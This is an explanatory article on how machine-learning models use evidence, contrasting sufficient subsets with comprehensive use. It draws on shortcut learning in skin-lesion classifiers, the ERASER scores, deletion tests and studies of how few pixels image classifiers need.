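# Sufficient and Comprehensive Use of Evidence in AI Models

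## What is the difference between sufficient and comprehensive use of evidence?

A machine-learning model usually receives more information than it needs. A photograph of a cow shows the animal's shape, the texture of its coat and the grass under it, and in most such photographs any one of these would be enough to predict the label "cow". A model makes *sufficient* use of its evidence when it relies on a part that is enough to determine its answer. It makes *comprehensive* use when its answer responds to all the relevant evidence. Two models can differ in this way and still give the same answer on every example tested.

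The study of this difference has no single founding paper, so an account of it has to draw on research into models that learn accidental regularities in their training data, methods for explaining single decisions, the accuracy that models lose in new settings, and the reasoning that language models write before they answer. These fields use some of the same words for different things, so an example helps to define the terms.

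### Two classifiers for skin lesions

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Each input is a photograph together with the lesion's size at the patient's last visit. A *cue* is any feature of the input that helps predict the right answer. Three cues are medical: a ragged outline, uneven colour, and growth since the last visit. They correspond to B, C and E in the dermatologists' ABCDE rule, which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) spells out as asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The hospital's archive also contains a fourth cue by accident, because its dermatologists tended to lay a ruler beside lesions that worried them. A ruler in the picture therefore predicts cancer too.

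The hospital trains two classifiers on this archive. The ruler model labels a photograph "malignant" whenever it contains a ruler, whatever the lesion looks like. The three-cue model labels a photograph "malignant" when at least two of the three medical cues are present. The hospital tests both models on photographs held back from the archive, and their scores are identical.

The hospital example is invented, but real classifiers have had the same problem with rulers. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist, helped to build a Stanford network that classified skin cancer about as well as 21 specialists. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, he explained that a ruler in the image made the algorithm more likely to classify the lesion as cancer. In the Stanford dataset, images with rulers were more often malignant. The SemanticLens researchers found a unit in another network that responds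 to measurement scale bars and contributes somewhat to a "melanoma" classification. Bissoto and colleagues, whose work *CAMEO* (2026) cites, found that classifiers trained on two standard collections of skin images stayed accurate even after the researchers had removed the lesion itself.

Newer, more general models use similar shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined OpenFlamingo, a family of models that take images and text and reply in words. Their analysis suggested that the blue and purple ink dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy influenced predictions. When they drew ink dots onto pictures of plain skin, one of the models gave a higher probability to "malignant". For another model in the family, a face or scalp in the background lowered that probability.

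The test does not separate the hospital's two classifiers because their training procedure is *underspecified*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for a procedure that can return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If the procedure selects models only by that score, it cannot distinguish between them, and which one it returns can depend on a choice as arbitrary as the random seed. More photographs from the same archive would not help the hospital choose between its classifiers.

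D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the hospital's case from a worse one. Ink markings may record something the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history. The best-scoring model then has to use the ink, and a model that uses only the medical cues has lower test accuracy. In the hospital's case, the three-cue model loses no accuracy, and the only problem is that its score does not distinguish it from other models.

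### What counts as enough

The *relevant evidence* is the set of cues that someone who understood the task would want the answer to depend on: outline, colour and growth, and not the ruler. That is a human judgement, and no statistic of the archive can settle it. A *sufficient subset* is easier to pin down. It is a part of the evidence that, kept alone, leaves the model's answer unchanged. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, give several versions, of which the probabilistic one is the most useful here:

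$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here x is the input, f(x) is the model's answer to it, and S is the chosen subset of x's features. Another input, z, is drawn from a distribution D and matches x on the features in S, but may differ everywhere else. S is sufficient if the model gives the same answer for z as for x with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance such as 0.05. A stricter version, which may be used for safety-critical systems, requires the answer to stay the same under *every* change to the other features within some range. A looser version, from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), replaces everything outside S with average values and requires the model's confidence to stay above a threshold.

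The whole input is always a sufficient subset of itself, so the interesting subsets are small. A *minimal sufficient subset* is a sufficient subset from which nothing can be removed without changing the answer. If a lesion has all three medical signs and a removed cue counts as absent, the three-cue model still answers "malignant" on outline and colour alone, but removing either of those changes the answer. Outline and colour therefore form a minimal sufficient subset, as does each of the other two pairs. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that a minimal subset need not be the smallest. For example, a model that answered "malignant" for either a ragged outline alone or uneven colour together with growth would have one minimal subset of one cue and another of two.

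*Redundancy* means that several pieces of evidence each support the same answer. Carter, Mueller and colleagues look for it by finding one sufficient subset, masking it, and searching what remains for the next, until the remainder no longer supports the decision. In one long beer review, they found three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for the model to predict a favourable rating of the aroma. The number of such groups depends on how the model combines cues. If any one alarming sign is enough for the model to predict "malignant", a lesion with three signs has three sufficient subsets of one sign each. If the model requires all three signs, the only sufficient subset contains all of them.

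A small sufficient subset is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the rest. Growth doesn't change the three-cue model's answer on the lesion just described, but it determines the answer for a lesion with a ragged outline and even colour. Comprehensive use describes how a model behaves over many inputs, and it is easy to miss when looking at a single input.

Whether a subset is sufficient also depends on the distribution D. Suppose that a ragged outline and a ruler always occur together in the archive. If we hold the outline fixed and draw matching photographs from the archive, every one contains a ruler, so the ruler model still predicts "malignant". The outline is therefore a sufficient subset under the formula, even though the model does not respond to outlines. If we add photographs from a clinic that owns no rulers, the outline is no longer sufficient. *Probabilistic Sufficient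 Explanations* (2021) argues for using the real distribution of features, because the guarantee then covers inputs the model is likely to receive. That is a good reason, but it also means that an explanation can cite one cue when the model relies on another that occurs with it in the data.

The source of the inputs affects what counts as "enough" in a second way. A ruler is enough to determine the ruler model's answer anywhere, but it is a reliable guide to the right answer only where dermatologists reserve rulers for suspicious lesions. In a clinic that photographs every lesion beside a ruler, the model will call all of them malignant.

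### Shortcuts and stable cues

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not under the conditions that matter. A *stable cue* is one whose relation to the answer stays the same when the source of the data changes. The ruler is a shortcut, while a ragged outline is a good candidate for a stable cue. Growth is a less certain candidate because its meaning depends on how long ago the last visit was.

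Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized the term *shortcut learning* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a perspective article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. As *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) recounts, Geirhos and others had shown a year earlier how to separate a classifier's response to an object's shape from its response to texture, and the new term provided a common frame for failures of that sort. Much of the phenomenon already had names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". Psychologists spoke of unintended cue learning in animals, such as rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

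Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned position. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. They write that this kind of training picks "any feature that is sufficient to reliably discriminate" between the categories in a given dataset.

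Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes two. Under the behavioural definition, a shortcut works on the training data but fails under distribution shift. Under the causal definition, a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and which therefore becomes unreliable once the process that generates the data changes. The ruler is a shortcut under both definitions. A cue that had no causal link to the answer but stayed reliable everywhere the model was used could be a shortcut under the causal definition but not the behavioural one. The behavioural definition is easier to test and is the one used here.

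*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests this in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. During training, each task is paired with its own irrelevant visual cue. At test time, the researchers swap the pairs and count how often the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. The hospital could do the same by photographing benign lesions with rulers and malignant ones without, and the two classifiers would then give different predictions.

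### How much evidence, which evidence, and how much of it reported

Discussions of evidence use often conflate three things: how much of the evidence a model uses, whether it uses the right evidence, and how fully it reports the evidence it uses.

The amount of evidence a model uses and the quality of that evidence can vary independently. A classifier that relied on growth alone would be as narrow as the ruler model, but its one cue would be medical, and it might work well in some clinics. A classifier that combined all three medical cues with the ruler would be comprehensive, since it responds to everything relevant, but it would also contain the shortcut. Ignoring information is not a fault in itself. Geirhos and colleagues note that a recognition system *should* disregard an object's position in the frame, but they worry about a model that disregards nearly everything people would rely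 on.

The evidence a model uses can also change with the prompt. Janizek and colleagues found that ink dots on pictures of darker skin raised a model's predicted probability of malignancy whether or not the prompt included worked examples. On pictures of lighter skin, the dots had this effect only when the prompt had no examples. An audit of that model with one prompt would therefore have been wrong about its behaviour with the other.

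An explanation can leave out evidence that the model used. An explanation of the three-cue model might cite only outline and colour, which would be correct and sufficient but would omit growth. *Can ensembles improve evidence recall?* (Beckh, Heuser and Rüping, 2025) studied this gap in medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis codes to clinical notes. Human annotators had marked some notes twice, once with enough text to justify each code and once with all the relevant text. The full marking contained roughly three times as much evidence. The words extracted as evidence from a single model covered about 60% of the full marking on average. Pooling the extracts of ten models raised that to about 87% but also added more irrelevant words. The test set had only 17 cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

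The difference can affect people, though. In psychiatric care, Beckh and colleagues note, the number and severity of signs such as self-harm help determine whether a patient needs a hospital bed. A single sign may be enough to justify the code but not to judge whether the patient needs a bed. They also warn that extracted evidence does not necessarily show how the model reached its prediction. A model may therefore list every supporting passage even though it used only one of them.

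### Two claims about narrow use

Two claims make the difference between sufficient and comprehensive use worth investigating. The first is that a model that relies on a small part of the evidence is less robust, meaning that it loses more accuracy when conditions change. Such a model is insensitive to the remaining features, so if the ones it relies on vanish, it has no other features to use. But using more cues also adds risk, because each added cue may fail. In the clinic without rulers, the classifier that uses all four cues could miss cancers that the three-cue model catches. Robustness may therefore depend on how stable the cues are and hardly at all on how many the model uses.

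The other claim is that narrow use of evidence is harder for people to oversee. One argument for it is that a shortcut can pass the usual checks. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, contrast such shortcuts with overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and scores poorly on test data. A model that relies on rulers scores well. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) adds that models may use features people cannot perceive, and that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer, can be unreliable. An argument against the claim is that a rule with one cue is about the easiest kind to state and judge. Any dermatologist who learned what the ruler model depends on would quickly reject it, whereas a rule that weighs many cues is harder to review.

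If either claim holds, the way a model uses evidence is an *alignment property*, meaning a trait that bears on whether the model does what its designers intended in situations where nobody has tested it. Accuracy on the archive is not enough to settle that, since both of the hospital's classifiers are accurate there and only one is fit for the clinic without rulers. Evidence use would be an alignment property if the hospital could have predicted which classifier was fit for that clinic by measuring evidence use beforehand.

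## How can one tell how much of the evidence a model uses?

The hospital could use a *deletion test* to measure how its classifiers use evidence. In this test, researchers run a model on an input, remove part of the input, run the model again and compare the two results. The part can be a patch of a photograph, a word, a column of a table or a step of written reasoning. If the result hardly changes, the model did not need that part, at least while it had the rest. Researchers can remove the evidence they think matters to measure its *necessity* (how much the answer or the confidence changes without it), or keep only that evidence to measure whether it is sufficient.

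### Scoring an explanation

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two directions into a pair of scores that many later papers use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven collections of English text, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and claims to check against Wikipedia. In each, human annotators marked *rationales*, the snippets that support the right label. A model, or a method that explains a model, can also produce a rationale, and the scores measure how far that rationale influenced the model's prediction:

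$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here x is the text, j is the label the model predicts for it, and m(x)_j is the probability the model gives that label. The rationale is r, and x∖r is the text without it. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the rationale the probability falls to 0.30, and with only the rationale it is 0.85. The comprehensiveness score is then 0.60 and the sufficiency score 0.05. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and a *low* sufficiency score, because the sufficiency score measures how far the probability falls when the model has only the rationale. Both scores can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale, which was supposed to support the label, raised the label's probability.

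Many explanation methods rank every word by importance instead of picking out a snippet. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the scores.

Both scores describe an explanation, not the model behind it. DeYoung and colleagues applied several rankings to the same classifier on the film reviews. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input, got an average comprehensiveness score of 0.187. A ranking by the network's attention weights got 0.129, and a random ranking got 0.058. Since the classifier didn't change, the differences came from the rankings.

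The name "comprehensiveness" can also mislead. If a model depended on a single word, an explanation that cited only that word would score almost perfectly on both measures, even though the model used very little of the evidence.

### Searching for a sufficient subset

The ERASER scores need a rationale to start from. The procedure that Carter and colleagues used on beer reviews finds one by querying the model, and it needs no access to the model's internal workings. It takes an input, a threshold for the model's confidence (0.7, say) and a neutral value to put in place of each removed feature, and it has two stages:

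1. Mask each remaining feature on its own and run the model. Permanently mask the feature whose loss leaves the confidence highest, then repeat with the features that remain until none is left. Record the order.
2. Start from the fully masked input and restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the one that lasted longest. Stop as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold.

The restored features are a sufficient subset. Carter and colleagues advise against skipping the second stage and stopping the removal just before confidence first falls below the threshold, because confidence can dip and recover. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and a model's confidence is 0.90 with five features, 0.80 with four, 0.65 with three, 0.75 with two and 0.30 with one. Stopping before the first dip would give a subset of four features, while the full procedure gives a subset of two. Such a dip can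 occur when one of the remaining features counts against the answer.

The first stage takes 5,050 runs of the model for a 100-word input. Carter and colleagues proved that removing any single feature from the resulting subset takes the confidence below the threshold. The subset may not be the smallest possible, however, because the procedure removes features one by one and never reconsiders a removal. The procedure returns nothing if the model gives the same answer to a fully masked input, because no particular feature is then responsible for the answer.

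### Four models and one lesion

The lesion in this example again has all three medical signs, and a removed sign counts as absent. Four models label the lesion "malignant", but they combine the signs differently. The last row of the table is the hospital's three-cue model.

| The model answers "malignant" if it finds | Size of smallest sufficient subset | Fewest removals that change the answer | Signs whose removal alone changes the answer |
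|---|---|---|---|
| a ragged outline, whatever else is there | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any of the three signs | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| all three signs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| at least two of the three signs | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The outline-only model and the any-sign model both have a smallest sufficient subset of one sign, even though the first ignores colour and growth and the second responds to either one on its own. The size of that subset therefore does not distinguish them. Counting the removals needed to change the answer does not distinguish the outline-only model from the model that requires every sign, because one removal is enough for both.

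The last column shows that deleting one sign at a time can mislead an auditor. The any-sign model and the two-sign model respond to all three signs, but no single deletion changes their answers. The signs are redundant, so when one is deleted, the other two still support the answer. An auditor who relied on single deletions would conclude that these two models use none of the signs and that the outline-only model at least uses the outline. Measuring confidence as well as the answer helps if confidence falls a little with each deletion, but if a model is almost certain, its confidence may barely change.

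Deleting whole subsets doesn't fully solve the problem. For the any-sign model, Carter and colleagues' repeated search for separate subsets correctly finds three subsets of one sign each. For the two-sign model, it might first find outline and colour. Growth is then the only sign left and is not enough by itself, so the search ends without listing growth, although the model responds to it. Carter and colleagues keep the subsets separate to limit the computation needed and keep the list short, but the list can then leave out evidence the model uses.

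### How sufficient subsets and answer-changing sets are related

A theorem links the table's two middle columns. A set of cues is *answer-changing* if altering only those cues' values can change the model's answer. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from doing so. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that every minimal sufficient subset is a minimal hitting set for the minimal answer-changing sets, and that every minimal answer-changing set is a minimal hitting set for the minimal sufficient subsets.

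Every sufficient subset must share at least one cue with every answer-changing set. If the two had no cue in common, someone could change the answer by altering the answer-changing set while leaving the whole subset alone, so the subset would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a subset overlaps with every answer-changing set, the cues outside it contain no complete answer-changing set. Altering those cues cannot change the answer, so the subset is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues obtain the full result from Reiter's work in the 1980s on finding faults in systems.

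For the any-sign model, each sign is a minimal sufficient subset. Only a set containing all three signs overlaps with every such subset, so it takes three removals to change the answer. For the model that demands all three signs, the only minimal sufficient subset is the full set of three, and removing any one sign changes the answer. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a similar small example, in which features 2 and 3 together form the only minimal sufficient subset and each alone is answer-changing.

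The theorem can also help find evidence that a person overlooks. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for any long text. For a short text, it predicts "read" if the thread is new, or if the thread is a follow-up and the author is known. Their example is a short text in a new thread by a known author, and they identify "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient subset. But "short and by a known author" is also sufficient, since the tree predicts "read" for such a text whether or not the thread is new. The answer-changing sets are length alone and thread and author together, so a hitting set needs length plus either of the other two.

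*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) includes a consequence of the theorem, that a cue belongs to some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it belongs to some minimal answer-changing set. We can reasonably say that a model uses a cue on a given input if the cue belongs to at least one such set. By this definition, the outline-only model uses only the outline, while the other three models use every sign. The full collection of minimal sufficient subsets therefore distinguishes narrow use from comprehensive use, which the size of the smallest subset cannot do.

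Finding the full collection is usually impractical, because even a single subset can be hard to compute. According to the review in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-hard for a decision tree, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and the problem is harder still for a neural network.

The theorem also assumes strict sufficiency, meaning that no change to the other cues can change the answer. Adding a cue to a strictly sufficient subset always leaves it sufficient, but if the answer only has to stay the same with high probability, adding a cue can make the subset insufficient. Suppose a model answers "malignant" for 96% of the lesions sent to a specialist clinic. If the required probability is 95%, the empty subset is sufficient for a malignant lesion with a smooth outline. Fixing the smooth outline may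 lower the probability to 80%, in which case the subset containing only the outline is not sufficient.

### What can go wrong with a deletion test

A model trained on whole sentences or whole photographs may behave oddly when given fragments. If its confidence falls after a deletion, the prediction may have depended on the missing evidence, or the remaining input may be unlike anything in the training data. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, point out that removing the words outside a rationale often leaves an ungrammatical string. In one of their examples, a model gave a favourable one-line film review a 0.6 probability of being positive, but gave 0.8 to the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" on its own. They conclude that the sufficiency score measures how much the surrounding words affect the prediction, in either direction. Across their tasks,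 the score was generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a language model of similar size. They suggest that the two may react differently to missing context such as connecting words.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted evidence. Carter and colleagues filled gaps with average values because zeros affected the predictions more. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested the reasons that language models cite for their decisions by blanking a feature or substituting a contrasting value. Both methods ranked the features similarly, but the stronger change gave higher necessity scores. The ranking is therefore easier to trust than the size of any one score, and scores from different kinds of deletion are not comparable.

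*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that the same language model can give different outputs to identical inputs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Because of this noise, an auditor who deletes a sentence once and sees a new answer has not yet shown that the sentence mattered.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies for the problem of unfamiliar inputs. One is to fill in the missing parts of the input with many plausible values and average the results. Another is to retrain the model on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model. The new model's accuracy on incomplete inputs shows how much information those inputs contain, which may be more than the original model used.

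There may also be no single right answer to report. The two-sign model has three minimal sufficient subsets of equal size on the example lesion, so if an explanation tool displays only one, the choice of which is arbitrary. Models with similar accuracy can also rely on different evidence. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the beer reviews and two on handwritten digits. In each pair, the subsets that were sufficient for one network were typically not sufficient for the other.

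Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, found a milder version of this disagreement in a much simpler setting. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four terms and trained five types of model on them, all with low error. A standard attribution method gave the four terms different weights for each model. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments, but for one of the networks the method ranked missed payments higher.

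### Sufficient for which inputs?

For the ruler model, a ragged outline was a sufficient subset only as long as ragged outlines and rulers occurred together. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, ICML 2026) proves a general version of this. If an explanation fits several inputs and the model does not give them all the same output, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. The only exceptions are explanations that already fix the output, such as "there is a ruler" for the ruler model.

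A sufficiency result therefore means little unless it comes with a description of the inputs used to test it. Written explanations have no obvious list of features to hold fixed, so Nguyen and colleagues have the language model write other inputs that fit its explanation, then check whether its output stays the same. By that measure, the models' explanations were generally insufficient.

Li proves a related result about any explanation that simplifies a model. Treat the explanation as a small model in its own right, and suppose that there is a region of inputs where its average error exceeds the full model's by δ. If a fraction λ of the data moves into that region, the explanation's extra error is at least

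$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

where ε₀ is the largest gap between the two errors on the original data. With δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and a fifth of the data moving, the extra error is at least 0.09. An explanation can thus look faithful on the archive and fail after a modest shift. The result is a warning about the worst case, though, since it assumes that the shift goes towards the region where the explanation is wrong.

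Weinbauer and colleagues showed that sufficient explanations can be impossible even when no unfamiliar inputs are involved. They call an explanation sufficient if every input that contains it gets the same label. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole first review does not guarantee a positive label. They proved that a method can give sufficient explanations for every input exactly when no input is contained in another with a different label. Photographs of a fixed size and tables with fixed columns always meet this condition, because one complete input cannot be part of another. Texts, molecules and proteins often do not. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contained such conflicts. In SST-2, a collection of film-review snippets, 21% of the items were contained in an item with the opposite label, although the figure is high partly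 because the collection includes fragments of its own sentences. In MUTAG, a set of molecules, the share was 14%.

Deletion tests avoid this obstacle because they only shrink the input, and no deletion turns "great" into "not great". Weinbauer and colleagues show that some explanation always passes this weaker test, but it may have no content, as with the two-sign model's "benign" answers. Removing signs from a lesion that the model classifies as benign never changes the answer to "malignant", so the empty subset passes the test for every such lesion. A deletion test can help explain this model's "malignant" answers but not its "benign" ones, which can only be explained by adding signs.

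### How human evidence scores

One can check these measures by applying them to evidence that people have picked out, known as human rationales. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* for six collections of text and four types of model. They adjusted both scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. Human rationales often scored poorly. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was the most accurate of the four, but in five of the six collections human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler. The rationales' comprehensiveness scores were best with RoBERTa, but only about 0.3 to 0.5.

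Individual cases show that low scores have several causes. In one task, the model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator had marked the release date but not the album's title, and the sufficiency score was 0.005. Another task was to detect personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. One comment contained two attacks, and the annotator had marked only one. That rationale got a perfect sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score of 0.001. The evidence was redundant, as in the any-sign model, so the unmarked attack was enough for the model to give the same answer.

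A third cause is the model's default answer. The attack detector predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale seemed almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the change in confidence between the full text and an empty one. After the correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

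They also compared accuracy on full texts with accuracy on the marked parts, with and without retraining. In four of the six collections, at least one version that used only the marked parts was more accurate than the full-text version. On one of them, a reading-comprehension task, the human rationales did not fully preserve the model's confidence but still improved its accuracy. A drop in confidence therefore does not always mean that useful evidence was lost. Carter and colleagues similarly found that, in beer reviews, the sentences a person had chosen as evidence often did not preserve the network's decision. This could mean that the person marked too little, that the model relies on something else, or that it handles fragments badly, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

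Carton and colleagues get further by moving a growing share of a rationale's words, chosen at random, to the rest of the text and tracking both scores. If the words are redundant, the shortened rationale stays sufficient for a long time, but the comprehensiveness score falls quickly because even a few words added to the rest of the text are enough to restore the answer. If the words depend on each other, sufficiency collapses early, and comprehensiveness falls slowly because the few words moved have little effect without the others. Rationales for film reviews and personal attacks were mostly redundant, while those for a task about whether one sentence follows from another were mostly interdependent. The any-sign model would produce the first pattern, and the model that requires all three signs would produce the second, so the method distinguishes models that look the same under single deletions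 and smallest subsets.

### Changing cues singly and in groups

A test must change cues in combination to distinguish narrow use from comprehensive use. Three cues have only eight combinations of present and absent, so the hospital could try them all. For each cue, it would then count the settings of the other two in which changing that cue changes the answer. For the outline-only model, the outline matters in all four settings, and colour and growth matter in none. For the two-sign model, each cue matters in the two settings where exactly one of the other signs is present. For the any-sign model, each cue matters only when the other two are absent, and for the model that requires all three, only when the other two are present.

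Twenty cues have more than a million combinations, so a larger test has to choose among them. Deleting cues one or two at a time would miss the any-sign model even with three cues, because one sign always remains. The hospital could also remove cues from a lesion that has every sign and add them to a lesion that has none. The first added sign changes the any-sign model's answer, and the first removed sign changes the demanding model's. The two-sign model's answer changes only when a second sign is added or removed. For larger sets, testing random groups of different sizes can reveal redundancy that no fixed pattern of deletions would find.

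Reversing a cue is often better than removing it, because the input still looks ordinary. For example, a lesion's irregular edge can be made smooth in a photograph instead of being covered with a grey patch. Reversal also puts cues in conflict, which shows how a model weighs them. The new value has to be plausible alongside the rest of the input, and some combinations may be so rare that the model's answer to them hardly matters. If the model's output varies between runs, each version of the input needs several runs, along with a comparison in which only something irrelevant changes, such as a comma.

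The hospital would also have to include cues that it does not want the model to use. If it adds the ruler as a fourth cue, the ruler model's answer changes with the ruler for all eight combinations of the medical signs, and never changes with the signs. The ruler never changes the three-cue model's answer.

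## How small a part of an image does a classifier need?

The hospital can test every combination because its lesions have only four cues. A photograph has thousands of pixels and no agreed list of cues, so researchers have mostly asked how few pixels a classifier needs to keep its answer. The best-known study, published by Carter and colleagues in 2021, is on *overinterpretation*, their term for when a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They tested the image networks of that time, so their figures do not describe current models.

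### Five per cent of the pixels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, such as ship and frog. Carter and colleagues trained three network designs on it: ResNet20, the larger ResNet18, and VGG16. For each photograph, they masked pixels one at a time, using the removal procedure they had earlier used on beer reviews, until only 5% were left, or about 51 pixels. They then ran the same network on this fragment. They also trained new networks on fragments alone and tested them on fragments of unseen photographs, to find out whether the pixels carried real information about the category or only triggered a quirk of one network.

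ImageNet has 1,000 categories and much larger photographs. Removing pixels one at a time would take about four billion runs of the network per image, so Carter and colleagues estimated each pixel's effect from the network's gradients, removed 100 pixels at a time and kept 10% of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network and share of pixels kept | Whole images | Pixels the network relied on most | Random pixels | New network trained on the relied-on pixels | New network trained on random pixels |
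|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

ResNet20 lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs when given only 5% of each one's pixels, and on average it was slightly more confident about these fragments than about the whole images. Four people who classified fragments of 100 photographs got only 19% right, where guessing would get 10%. They got 40% right with 30% of the pixels and 68% with half the pixels. People get about 94% right on complete CIFAR-10 photographs.

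Fragments that were enough for one network to classify an image were rarely enough for another. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. This difference is another example of underspecification.

The results on ImageNet are less striking. ResNet50's accuracy fell 31 points on its own fragments, and a new Inception network trained on a *random* tenth of the pixels still reached 64.5%. A tenth of an ImageNet photograph is nearly 9,000 pixels, almost nine times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 photograph. These pixels are scattered evenly, so they probably preserve a coarse view of the scene.

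On ImageNet, the surviving pixels often lay outside the object. They traced the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and lay in the sky in one of a traffic light. Their exact positions are less certain than the accuracy figures. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20's fragments clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the procedure broke ties between equally unimportant pixels, and the faster gradient method produced fragments near the edges, while the slower method did not. The sky pixels were also only one sufficient subset, so the network may have responded to the traffic light too.

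### What the retrained networks learned

Carter and colleagues infer from the retraining results that the fragments contain statistical patterns that hold across the whole dataset. However, the first network processed the complete photograph before the procedure selected the pixels that best supported that network's answer. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal the answer, even if the pixels themselves contain little information.

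Supplementary results suggest that networks trained on fragments chosen with another network may have partly learned to recognize that network's answer. A ResNet20 normally reaches 92.5% accuracy on whole images, but one trained and tested on fragments chosen with ResNet18 reached 94.9%. A ResNet18 trained on ResNet20's fragments fell to 92.5%. In both cases, the accuracy was about the same as that of the network used to choose the pixels.

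CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. ResNet20 scored 69.4% on these images, and the networks retrained on 5% fragments scored 70.6% on fragments of them. These scores do not establish that a model can discard nearly all of its evidence without becoming less robust, because a network that had the whole damaged image had already selected the pixels. The experiment therefore cannot show how a model that saw only a few pixels from the start would cope with damaged images. On complete, undamaged photographs, the retrained ResNets got only about 21% right, although complete photographs are also unlike anything in their training data.

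### Larger subsets and correct answers

The finding most relevant to robustness is that photographs a network classified correctly had larger sufficient subsets than ones it got wrong. Carter and colleagues found this at every confidence threshold they tried, for all three designs, on both ordinary and damaged images. The networks were less confident about the photographs they misclassified, but that can't explain the result. Lower confidence would normally make the subsets *larger*, because fewer pixels can be removed before confidence drops below the threshold.

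The comparison is a correlation within a single network. An unusual or unclear photograph might cause both a small subset and a wrong answer, in which case making the network use more pixels would not help.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) later found the reverse using a different measure, the fewest pixels that preserve a classifier's top answer, whatever its confidence. Across 15 ImageNet models, misclassified photographs needed slightly more pixels than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6% of the image's area. Comparing models also gives little support to the idea that small subsets mean poor accuracy. EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average and classified 89.4% of the sample correctly. The older Inception v3 needed about 24% and classified 80% correctly. Kelly and colleagues still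 worry that the large models' small subsets are a sign of overfitting.

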